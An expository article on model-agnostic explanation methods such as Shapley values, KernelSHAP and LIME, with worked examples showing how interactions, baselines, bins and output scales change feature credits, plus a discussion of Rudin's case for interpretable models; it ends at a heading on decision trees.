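# Model-agnostic explanation methods and how they fit the structure of the model being explained

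## What model-agnostic methods do and what it means for them to fit a model

A machine-learning model takes a set of inputs, called features, and returns a prediction. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and years in the current job and return a probability of repayment. If the model is a short formula, a person can tell how much each feature matters by reading it. Nobody can do that with a forest of a thousand decision trees or a neural network with millions of weights, so researchers have developed many techniques for explaining such models after training.

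A *model-agnostic* method builds an explanation using only the inputs fed to a model and the outputs recorded for them. It doesn't use the model's internals, so the same method works on a regression, a random forest or a neural network. A *model-specific* method relies on those internals, such as the splits in a tree or the weights of a network.

The main attraction of model-agnostic methods is that they can be applied to any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) that this lets a team replace one model with another and keep the same form of explanation, or compare two very different models. The explanation can also use different features from the model's own. For example, a text classifier may represent words as long lists of numbers, but the explanation can still be in words.

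Models often have a structure that their builders know. One model may add up the scores of several smaller models, another may pass its output to a second model, and another may take as input ten columns that all describe the same thing. An explanation built only from outputs contains no record of this structure. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the limits of query-only access, because it keeps evaluators from studying a system's components separately, which is how engineers normally trace a fault. Here, an explanation method *fits* a model when its explanations combine in the way the model's parts do. We can calculate whether the common methods fit a model, and the arithmetic is easy in small cases.

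### Levels of access

Users can have different levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, a user can send an input and get back only the final answer, such as "approve" or a paragraph of text. At the next level, the model also returns a probability for each possible answer. The level above that adds gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. For a neural network, software computes gradients by working backwards through the layers. Full access adds everything else inside the model, including weights, tree splits and the activity of individual neurons. Casper and colleagues borrow terms from security testing for these levels, calling query-only access black-box, full access white-box, and the levels in between grey-box.

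Model-agnostic methods need a model's outputs, and some also need probabilities, so whether probabilities are available can decide which method is usable. *PromptExp* (2024), which explains how the parts of a prompt affect a language model's answer, offers three query-based variants. Two need only the output text, and the other also needs logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, which some services withhold.

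Gradients are the awkward case. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) puts gradient-based techniques on the white-box side, and notes that they require a differentiable model, one whose output changes smoothly. That rules out a decision tree, whose output moves in jumps. But a gradient is a fact about the function from inputs to outputs, and a user can approximate it from outside by nudging a feature up and down and dividing the difference in output by the size of the nudge. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) builds its explanations on gradients estimated from queries in this spirit. So the gradient level is less a wall than a price, payable in extra queries. (On a tree the estimate comes out as zero almost everywhere, which is correct and of no use to anybody.)

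An explanation can be model-agnostic in definition even when the algorithm that computes it is model-specific. For example, a counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the outcome. This definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so it applies to any model. But finding a good counterfactual by queries alone can be very hard, and *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (Artelt and Hammer, 2019) collects algorithms that use a model's internals to do it efficiently. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) sorts counterfactual algorithms by whether they need complete internals, gradients or just the prediction function. Only those that need just the prediction function run on every model.

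### The shared scheme

Model-agnostic methods look more different than they are. Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, took a dozen or so of them apart and found the same four steps in each:

1. Sample some inputs, usually rows of existing data.
2. Intervene: change the values of some features.
3. Query the model on the changed inputs.
4. Aggregate the outputs into a number, a curve or a simpler model.

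A lender could use permutation importance to find out how much a model relies on income. The lender would sample a thousand past applicants, shuffle their incomes among them, run the model again, and measure how much its error rises. The other methods differ in what they change and how they summarize the results.

| Method | Change to the inputs | What the outputs become | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
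| Local surrogates (LIME) | Many random variations on one input | A simple model fitted to the outputs, with nearby variations counting most | Local |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | Features switched between reference and actual values, in many combinations | Each feature's average effect when it switches | Local, though users often average over many predictions |
| Permutation importance | One column shuffled across the data | Rise in the model's error | Global |
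| Partial dependence and its relatives | One feature moved through a range of values | A curve of the average output, or one curve per row | Global, or local for single-row curves |
| Counterfactuals | Trial changes to one input | The smallest change that alters the outcome | Local |
| Rules (anchors) | Some features held fixed while the rest vary | An if-then rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same | Local |
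| Variance-based indices | All inputs drawn at random from chosen distributions | The share of output variance due to each input or group of inputs | Global |

Counterfactuals and rules fit the scheme a little loosely, because the search for them repeats the intervention and the query until some condition holds. Local surrogates also fit it loosely, because their aggregation step trains another model. Scholbeck and colleagues accept this as aggregation, which seems fair because a fitted line summarizes the points it was fitted to.

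*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies the methods differently. It describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how the method removes a feature, what behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results. The choice of behaviour is easy to overlook, but it can change which features appear to matter. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a model on a small dataset with 20 random features and a random target unrelated to any of them. The model overfitted to chance patterns in the data. Permutation importance on fresh data rated every feature as irrelevant, while average Shapley values showed that the model relied on many of them. Both results are correct, because the model uses these features even though none of them helps it predict well.

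### Where the methods came from

The oldest idea in the table comes from statistics. In 1948 Wassily Hoeffding showed how to break a function of several inputs into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and so on. In 1990 Ilya Sobol used this decomposition to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs. By then sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to its inputs, was already an established discipline among people who ran computer simulations. It has since spread through engineering, hydrology and economics.

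Machine learning researchers arrived at much of this independently. In 2001 Leo Breiman introduced column shuffling for random forests only, and Jerome Friedman introduced partial dependence. Others generalised column shuffling to all models in 2018. Lloyd Shapley devised Shapley values in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko were applying them to single predictions by 2009. LIME followed in 2016, and *Nothing Else Matters* introduced anchors the same year. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) then presented SHAP as a common framework for several earlier attribution methods, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals with European data-protection law in mind.

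Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that model-agnostic explanation is sensitivity analysis applied to machine learning, and that the newer field has reinvented existing ideas and given too little credit. They see partial dependence, for example, as a redevelopment of part of Hoeffding's decomposition. The case is strong for any method that varies inputs and measures outputs, which includes every method in the table. The two fields differ in practice, though. Simulation modellers can often vary each input freely over its range because their equations hold throughout. A machine-learning model has learned from data whose features vary together, and parts of the input space contain no data. Its outputs there need not reflect anything in the world.

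### Local and global explanations, and the baseline

A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why the model gave an applicant a 30% chance of repayment. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole data set. Averaging local explanations often produces a global one. For example, averaging the single-row curves in the table gives partial dependence, but the average can hide how much the curves differ. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that local explanations of a flexible model may be inconsistent with one another, because the model can use a feature differently depending on the values of the other features.

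Sensitivity analysts use "local" and "global" in a slightly different sense from machine learning. They call an analysis local if it stays at one point of the input space, and global if all inputs vary at once. A Shapley explanation of one applicant is local in the machine-learning sense, yet it usually draws on a table of other applicants.

Those other applicants are needed because a model generally cannot run with a feature missing. To find out what income contributed, the user has to replace its value, and the *baseline* is the reference input, or set of inputs, that supplies the replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a sample from the training set, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of an image. If the baseline is a set of inputs, the user must also decide whether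 to draw replacement values without regard to the features that stay or to draw only values that plausibly occur with them. The two methods agree when the features are independent, but in general not otherwise.

### One prediction, several answers

Take a model with two features, f = x1 + x1·x2. The prediction to explain is the one at (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0). Mixing the two points gives four possible inputs, with these outputs:

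- f(0,0) = 0
- f(1,0) = 1
- f(0,1) = 0
- f(1,1) = 2

The prediction is 2 above the baseline, so there are 2 units of credit to hand out.

One way to assign credit is to start at the baseline and switch on each feature by itself. Switching on x1 raises the output from 0 to 1, and switching on x2 does not change it, so the credits are 1 and 0. Their sum is 1, which is one less than the total change of 2. Another way is to start at (1,1) and switch off each feature by itself. The output drops from 2 to 0 without x1 and from 2 to 1 without x2, so the credits are 2 and 1. Their sum is 3, which is one more than the total change.

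The missing unit and the surplus unit are both the 1 that the term x1·x2 adds only when both features are on. This term is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other. Switching on each feature alone from the baseline credits that 1 to neither feature, while switching off each alone when both are on credits it to each of them.

Each method needs some way to settle this, and Covert and colleagues catalogue the options. Applied to the example, they come out as follows.

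| Rule | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off alone | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Additive formula fitted to the four points, equal weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The same, with a point's weight cut to a quarter for each feature switched off | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Average output while the feature is on | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

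The fitted formulas are a simplified version of LIME that omits the penalty it usually adds to keep explanations short. As the weights concentrate on the points nearest (1,1), the fitted credits move towards 2 and 1, the same credits that switching features off gives. How strongly the weights favour nearby points therefore determines how much of the interaction each feature receives. The last row is the rule used by RISE, a method for images.

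Only the Shapley value guarantees in general that the credits add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, a property called *completeness*. Computing it exactly generally requires querying the model on every combination of features, which is over a million queries for 20 features, whereas switching single features on or off takes about one query per feature.

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) describes the disagreement in general form. A "pure" effect leaves out all interactions, a "full" effect counts every interaction the feature takes part in, and the Shapley value is a "partial" effect that splits each interaction equally among its members. For the function x1 + x2 + x3 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, with independent features that average zero, the credit to x1 at (1,1,1) is 1 as a pure effect, 3 as a full effect, and 1 + 1/2 +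 1/3, or about 1.83, as a Shapley value. The three effects are equal when the function has no interactions, and they differ more as interactions are added.

None of these answers is a mistake, because each depends on the comparison being made. Changing the baseline changes that comparison, even though the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey work through x1·x2 at (1,1), where each feature gets one half against the baseline (0,0), but x2 gets all the credit against (1,0). The same happens with x1 + x1·x2. Only x2 differs from the baseline (1,0), so switching on, switching off and the Shapley value all give 0 to x1 and 1 to x2.

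The example contains an effect of x1, no effect of x2 alone, and an interaction, and no rule can represent these three facts separately with only two credits. How much this matters in practice depends on the data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations back into predictors and measures how much accuracy they retain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the black-box model scored 0.917 and an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature scored 0.900. The predictors built from explanations came close to the black box. This result is encouraging for additive explanations on those data sets, but all the rebuilt predictors were sums of single-feature terms, so an explanation could not score higher by conveying an interaction.

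### Three tests of fit

A method that uses only a model's outputs must give the same explanation for any two models whose outputs match on every input, provided the queries and random draws are the same. This property, called *implementation invariance*, limits what "fitting the structure" can mean. For example, someone may have built a model of the function x1 + x1·x2 as a sum of two terms or as the product x1·(1 + x2), and no set of queries will reveal which. But when the structure is known from another source, one can check whether the explanations behave sensibly.

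**The sum test** checks whether the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. The example model is the sum of x1 and x1·x2. Shapley values give x1 and x2 credits of 1 and 0 for the first term and 0.5 each for the second. These add up to 1.5 and 0.5, which match the credits for the full model. Switching on and switching off also pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one of these methods over another. For counterfactuals, it is unclear what passing would mean, because "earn 5,000 more" and "pay off the car" cannot be added to produce an explanation.

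When one model feeds another, correct explanations of each model can combine in the obvious way into a wrong explanation of the whole. Scholbeck and colleagues, in their paper on sensitivity analysis, describe such systems as the normal case in fields like climate science, where models of the ocean, the atmosphere and the ice exchange outputs. Suppose the example is a credit score and a second model approves anyone whose score reaches 2. The approval depends only on the score, so it is attributed entirely to the score. Dividing that attribution in proportion to the score's own Shapley values gives x1 three quarters and x2 one quarter. But of the four possible inputs, only (1,1) leads to approval, so both features are equally necessary, and the Shapley values of the whole chain are one half each.

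The **regrouping test** checks whether an explanation stays the same when someone merges columns or writes the same information differently. For the model x1·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros, each feature has a Shapley value of one third. If x2 and x3 are merged into a single feature, it gets one half, although the two had two thirds between them. Re-encoding can also change the values. In the running example, x2 can be replaced with the total t = x1 + x2 without losing information, since x2 = t − x1. The predictions do not change, but the Shapley value of x1 falls from 1.5 to 1, because setting t to zero while keeping x1 now means setting x2 to −1, an input that the original encoding never used.

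## A model that is a sum of parts

A points-based credit score is a sum. It gives so many points for income and so many for years in the current job, and the total decides. Statisticians call such a model a *generalized additive model* and write it as

f(x) = c + g1(x1) + g2(x2) + … + gM(xM)

where c is a constant and each g is a curve that depends on one feature. The curves can have any shape, including steps. Model-agnostic methods fit this structure better than any other, and for marginal Shapley values the fit is exact.

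### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and the baseline supplies the others. For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S, so the formula averages this change over all orderings.

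In the running example, x1 + x1·x2 at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), every fraction is one half, and the four outputs listed earlier give

- φ1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 1.5
- φ2 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 1) = 0.5

Shapley derived the formula from conditions that a fair division should meet. In the usual modern list there are four:

- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the whole change from the baseline.
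- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same credit.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets nothing.
- **Linearity:** the credits for a sum of two models are the sums of the credits for each.

No other rule meets all four conditions. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different list. Its main condition is consistency, which requires that a feature's credit not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before to every set. They drop symmetry as redundant, which seems to be a mistake, because symmetry is needed to exclude rules that favour one order of features. A rule that always switches on x1 before x2 meets their remaining conditions and gives credits of 1 and 1 in the example.

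### What Shapley values return for a sum

For an additive model the formula collapses. Marginal Shapley values draw the absent features without regard to the ones kept, so v(S) consists of the constant c, the term gj(xj) for every feature in S, and the average of gj over the baseline for every feature outside S. When feature i joins S, the average of gi gives way to gi(xi) and nothing else changes. Therefore

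v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = gi(xi) − average of gi

and S has dropped out of the right-hand side. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these differences with weights that sum to 1, so it equals the same number: the feature's own term minus that term's average.

Suppose a score gives an applicant 12 points for income, and the reference applicants average 9. The Shapley value of income is 3, whatever the applicant's other features are. If the term is a straight line w·x, the value is w times the distance of x from its average, a special case that Lundberg and Lee give. Correlation between features does no harm, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its parts vary together. (Conditional Shapley values lose this, since keeping one feature shifts the averages of the features correlated with it.)

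Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove a more general version and test it in practice. They trained an additive model on US census data about commuting, then ran the default version of KernelSHAP, a sampling method for Shapley values, on the model's outputs. For the place-of-work feature, the attributions fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. That curve was a step function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Shapley values recover it because they compare the case with the baseline rather than measuring the model's slope around the case.

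### KernelSHAP

The Shapley formula needs v for every set of features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the calculation into a regression that can run on a sample of the sets:

1. Draw a *mask*, a row with a one or a zero for each feature. A one keeps the feature's actual value, and a zero replaces it with a baseline value.
2. Query the model on the resulting input, once for each row of the baseline set, and average the outputs. This is v for that mask.
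3. Give the mask the weight (M − 1) / [C(M,k) · k · (M − k)], where k is the number of ones and C(M,k) is the number of different masks with k ones.
4. After drawing many masks, fit the linear formula φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φM·zM to the averages by weighted least squares, where z1 to zM are the entries of the mask. Force the fit to be exact for the mask of all zeros and the mask of all ones.

If the fit uses every mask, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the running example, only two masks remain after the forced ones, (1,0) with output 1 and (0,1) with output 0. They have equal weight, so the fit minimizes (1 − φ1)² + (0 − φ2)² subject to φ1 + φ2 = 2. This again gives φ1 = 1.5 and φ2 = 0.5.

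The weights are largest for masks that show a feature acting by itself or on top of all the others. With 15 features, a mask with a single 1 weighs 1,716 times as much as a mask with seven 1s. A mask with fourteen 1s weighs the same as a mask with a single 1, so the weights do not measure closeness to the case.

On an additive model, v is linear in the mask, so the regression can fit it exactly. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that the sampled estimate is then exact once the masks vary enough to determine every coefficient. For 20 features, 19 suitable masks plus the two forced ones can replace the roughly one million that the full formula needs. On other models, sampling leaves an error, which Sarpong and Commey note has both bias and variance. Newer estimators reduce this error with a more flexible fit. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes PolySHAP, which fits a polynomial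 in the mask entries and then computes that polynomial's Shapley values.

### LIME

LIME also perturbs, queries and fits, but its designers chose the samples and weights by judgement rather than deriving them from axioms. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it mainly for text and images. There a zero in the mask deletes a word or greys out a patch of the picture. For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the software does by default with continuous features:

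1. Cut each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data.
2. Draw 5,000 artificial inputs. For each feature, pick one of the four bins at random, then pick a value inside it from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Query the model on every artificial input.
4. Recode each input as ones and zeros, with a one wherever a feature falls in the same bin as the case to be explained.
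5. Weight each input by exp(−h/2ν²), where h is its number of zeros and ν is a width that the user can set.
6. Fit a linear formula to the recoded inputs by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficients are the explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as the square root of 0.75·M. The weighting is only weakly local at that width, because an input with every feature in the wrong bin still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, compared with 1 for an input with every feature in the right bin.

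#### Why the coefficients are linear in the outputs

Put the recoded inputs in a matrix Z, with a column of ones for the constant, the weights in a diagonal matrix W, and the model's outputs in a column y. The ridge solution is

β = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀW y

where λ is the penalty and I is the identity matrix. The model enters only through y. Everything to the left of y comes from the samples, the weights and the penalty, so with those fixed, β is a fixed matrix times the outputs. If a model is the sum of two others, its outputs are the sums of their outputs, and its coefficients are the sums of their coefficients. LIME in this form passes the sum test. A random forest averages its trees, for instance, so the LIME explanation of the forest is the average of the LIME explanations of the trees.

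If each run draws new artificial inputs, the runs use different matrices, and the coefficients for the parts add up only roughly to those for the whole model. Garreau and von Luxburg explained two smooth functions and then their sum, and the coefficients added up to within the sampling noise. They also prove that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows, although a narrow width and many features can make the number of samples needed impractical. A user can avoid the problem by reusing the same random seed, since LIME's samples do not depend on the model.

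Feature selection does more damage, and no number of samples repairs it. To keep explanations short, the original LIME first picks K features with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits using only those. Which features survive depends on y. Take K = 1 and balanced samples, and write z1, z2, z3 for the recoded features:

- 3·z1 + 2·z2 gets the explanation "z1: 3".
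- 2·z2 + 3·z3 gets the explanation "z3: 3".
- Their sum, 3·z1 + 4·z2 + 3·z3, gets the explanation "z2: 4".

The explanation of the whole model contains only one feature, and that feature appears in neither part's explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg leave feature selection out of their analysis, so their guarantees cover LIME only with that step turned off.

#### What LIME returns for a sum

With feature selection off, many samples and a negligible penalty, their formula for an additive model becomes simple. A feature's coefficient is the average of its term within the case's own bin, minus the average of its term over the other bins. The other features' terms and the width ν cancel out. With four bins, the coefficient is 4/3 times the gap between the average in the case's bin and the average over all bins, which is the Shapley value averaged over the case's bin and multiplied by 4/3.

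Because of this blur, all cases in the same set of bins get the same explanation even if their predictions differ, so LIME's credits cannot satisfy completeness in general. The credits also depend on the choice of bins. For example, if a term equals x and the training values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, a case at 0.5 can get very different coefficients. With four bins, the case's bin runs from 0 to 5 and the coefficient is 3.33. With five bins, it runs from −2 to 2, the exact middle of the range, and the coefficient is 0. The Shapley value is 0.5, since the case is almost average, so by that standard the default four-bin answer is worse than the five-bin one. Garreau and von Luxburg, however, regard the zero coefficient as a defect, because a change of bins has erased a feature that the model uses.

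### A change of output scale

Additive models that predict yes or no usually add their parts in *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. An S-shaped curve then converts the total to a probability, so the parts sum to the model's output in log-odds but not in probability.

Take a model whose log-odds are −2 + x1 + 4·x2, with baseline (0,0) and the case (1,1). In log-odds the credits are 1 and 4, as the proof requires. The probabilities for the four possible inputs are:

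- 0.119 at (0,0)
- 0.269 at (1,0)
- 0.881 at (0,1)
- 0.953 at (1,1)

Switching on x1 adds 0.150 to the probability if x2 is off but only 0.072 if x2 is on, because the curve flattens near 1. The average is 0.11, and the same calculation for x2 gives 0.72. Converting log-odds to probabilities has created an interaction that is absent from the log-odds. A yes-or-no decision based on the same model changes the scale again, and the credits then depend on the cut-off.

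| Output explained | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Approval at a probability of 0.5 or more | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Approval at a probability of 0.9 or more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The share of x1 is 20% in the first row, 13% in the second, 0% in the third and 50% in the last, even though the coefficients are the same in every row.

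When the baseline is a set of reference cases, a feature's credit can even change sign between log-odds and probability. Suppose a model with one feature gives two reference applicants log-odds of 0 and 4, and gives the applicant being explained 1.9. The reference log-odds average 2, so the feature's credit is −0.1 in log-odds. The reference applicants' probabilities are 0.5 and 0.982, which average 0.741, and the applicant's is 0.870, so the feature's credit is +0.13 in probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, study this effect in two-feature models with normally distributed inputs. They find that explanations of the log-odds, the probability and the final decision can disagree about a feature's sign and about which feature matters most. Near the cut-off, a tiny change in the applicant's features can also make the credits for the decision jump.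 In real data, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows the ranking of important features changing between log-odds and probability.

The flattening can hide evidence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a hospital triage note with two redundant warning signs. Removing one cuts the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper's remedy is to run KernelSHAP on log-odds. Users don't need access to the model's internals to do this, because they can calculate log-odds from probabilities, but seeing only the final decision isn't enough.

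The order of operations matters, though. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the log-odds of an average probability differ in general from the average log-odds. For the two reference applicants above, the average log-odds are 2, but the average probability of 0.741 corresponds to log-odds of 1.05. A user who averages first and converts afterwards would credit the applicant's feature with +0.85 instead of −0.1. To recover the sum inside the model, convert every output before averaging. (The paper's own measure averages probabilities, because it is after a different quantity: how much an applicant's characteristics reveal about default in the population.)

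Log-odds aren't the right scale for every reader. A borrower probably cares about the chance of approval, and on that scale the effect of x1 does depend on x2. Problems arise when an explanation doesn't name its scale. LIME's designers defined it on probabilities, while Bordt and von Luxburg ran their check on the model's raw score, so the two methods can disagree about an additive classifier because of scale alone. Scale also matters for models that aren't additive. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the words of a prompt by their gradient-based influence on the next word. Rankings based on that word's raw score, its log-probability and its probability had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with one another.

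### Interactions

The proof fails for x1 + x1·x2 because of the product. Adding x1 to the set S raises v by 1 if S lacks x2 and by 2 if S contains it, so the increase depends on S. Bordt and von Luxburg show that, once the baseline is chosen, any model splits in exactly one way into single-feature terms, pair terms and so on, much as in Hoeffding's decomposition, and that the Shapley values divide each term equally among its features.

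When an explanation gives one number per feature, a reader cannot separate the feature's own effect from its share of interactions. For example, the additive model 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 has the same Shapley values at (1,1) as x1 + x1·x2. In x1·x2 − x1·x3 at (1,1,1), the Shapley value of x1 is zero because x1 gets +0.5 from the first term and −0.5 from the second. A reader would think the model ignores x1, though it appears in both terms.

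LIME has the same difficulty with interactions. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain how a neural network that took in whole sentences judged "This is not bad." Both "not" and "bad" got positive weights, because only the two words together made the sentence positive. Those weights are reasonable for this sentence but a poor guide to others that contain "bad". Interactions also make LIME's coefficients depend on the width setting, which cancels out for additive models. On a model of wine quality, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that changed sign as the width varied.

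Bordt and von Luxburg's answer is to report more numbers. Their *n-Shapley values* give a credit to every group of up to n features, and all the credits together still account for the prediction. With n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values. With n = 2, each pair gets its own entry, and the method takes half of that entry back from each member. In the running example, the pair's entry is

v(both) − v(x1 only) − v(x2 only) + v(neither) = 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1

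so x1 goes from 1.5 to 1 and x2 from 0.5 to 0. The explanation is now 1 for x1, 0 for x2 and 1 for the pair, which is the model as written. With more than two features, the pair's entry averages this difference over the sets of other features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has no interaction among more than n features, its marginal n-Shapley values recover every term exactly. Two other Shapley-based measures of interaction, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-SHAP, do so as well.

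Including interactions makes an explanation longer and harder to estimate. For a model with 20 features, each prediction's explanation needs 210 numbers if it includes pairs, and 1,350 if it also includes triples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested estimation on checkerboard functions, whose output depends on several features jointly but not on any smaller group of them. With enough samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction reliably but not measure it well. With too few samples, the estimates showed spurious effects of smaller groups.

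They also measured how much interaction various trained models contain. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the training cases most similar to the new one, contained a lot of interaction and tended to be less accurate than a purely additive model. Yet it is easy to explain by showing the similar cases. If a model's structure is simple but isn't a sum, a method that describes everything in sums will make it look complicated.

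### Models readable by construction

The explanation of an additive model can be exact, but anyone who has the model could read the same curves directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a more general objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation used alongside the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for a tenth of cases, a user can't tell whether the present case is one of them. Rudin concludes that people should build models they can read for high-stakes decisions.

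The argument holds only if readable models are also accurate enough. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth for tables of meaningful features. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. A machine-learned list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also points out that more inputs create more chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item questionnaires contain at least one error.

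Explanations can also identify the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to a record of COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that if the tool uses age and criminal history in a non-linear way, a linear approximation can pick up race as a stand-in for them. This objection applies less to the methods in this section, because they change the inputs and query the model itself, which ProPublica could not do. For example, a feature that a model never uses gets a marginal Shapley value of zero.

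The *explainable boosting machine* is a good test of the premise about accuracy because it is additive by design. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a sum of one-feature curves, to which the software can add a limited number of pair terms. Training cycles through the features one at a time and makes a very small correction on each visit, so that no feature gets extra credit merely for coming first. The finished model is a set of lookup tables. To predict, it looks up one number per term, adds them, and for a yes-or-no question converts the total from log-odds to a probability. The numbers it looks up are an exact explanation in log-odds. If each curve averages zero over the baseline and there are no pair terms, they are also the marginal Shapley values.

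Nori and colleagues report that the explainable boosting machine scored 0.928 at predicting income from census data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Two widely used black-box methods based on boosted trees scored 0.928 and 0.922. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared the explainable boosting machine with boosted trees, neural networks and large models pretrained on tables. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, and the best of the alternatives named scored 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while that alternative needed over 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Rudin's premise holds up well for tables like these. Rudin did not mean it to cover every kind of data in the same way, and Ribeiro and colleagues had already argued that no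 short list of rules or additive model could judge the sentiment of sentences accurately.

A harder objection to answer comes from those who have no say in which model gets built, such as a hospital buying a diagnostic system, a regulator inspecting a lender, or a journalist investigating a court's risk score. Telling them to use a readable model doesn't help, because the model already exists and belongs to someone else. Rudin proposes changing the rules. One proposal would ban black boxes in certain high-stakes uses wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker one would require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Both would help future buyers more than someone who faces a decision today.

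*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Doctors' explanations of their own judgements often don't reproduce their reasoning either. The paper cites an experiment by Senoner and co-authors (2024) in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the system. It also cites Jesus and co-authors (2021), who found that explanations can make human-AI teams perform worse. Because explanations help in some cases but not others, their benefit has to be measured for each use.

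*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers a company that must explain its decisions to people whose interests conflict with its own. Because many explanations are defensible, the company can pick the ones that suit it, and nobody outside can detect this. For example, it could choose whichever of the baselines, bins and output scales described above favor it. The paper recommends testing the decisions directly.

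Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated to read from models that are merely secret, and notes that COMPAS, going by its documentation, would be readable if its owner published it. If a secret model is additive and returns a score or a probability, an outsider who can query it can recover all of it. Changing one feature at a time traces that feature's curve up to a constant. The pair calculation above tests whether the model is additive, because the result must be zero for every pair of features in a sum. For the classifier with log-odds of −2 + x1 + 4·x2, it gives 3 − (−1) − 2 + (−2) = 0. The same calculation gives −0.08 on that model's probabilities, so an outsider who didn't first convert them to log-odds would wrongly conclude that the model is not additive.

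## Two decision trees that compute the same function

Implementation invariance is easiest to check on decision trees. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether x1 is below 0, and returns the number stored at the leaf it reaches. Two trees can apply different series of tests and still return the same number for every input. A method that satisfies implementation invariance must give both trees the same explanation. TreeSHAP, the SHAP software's algorithm for trees, has two variants, and only one meets this requirement.

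### The two trees

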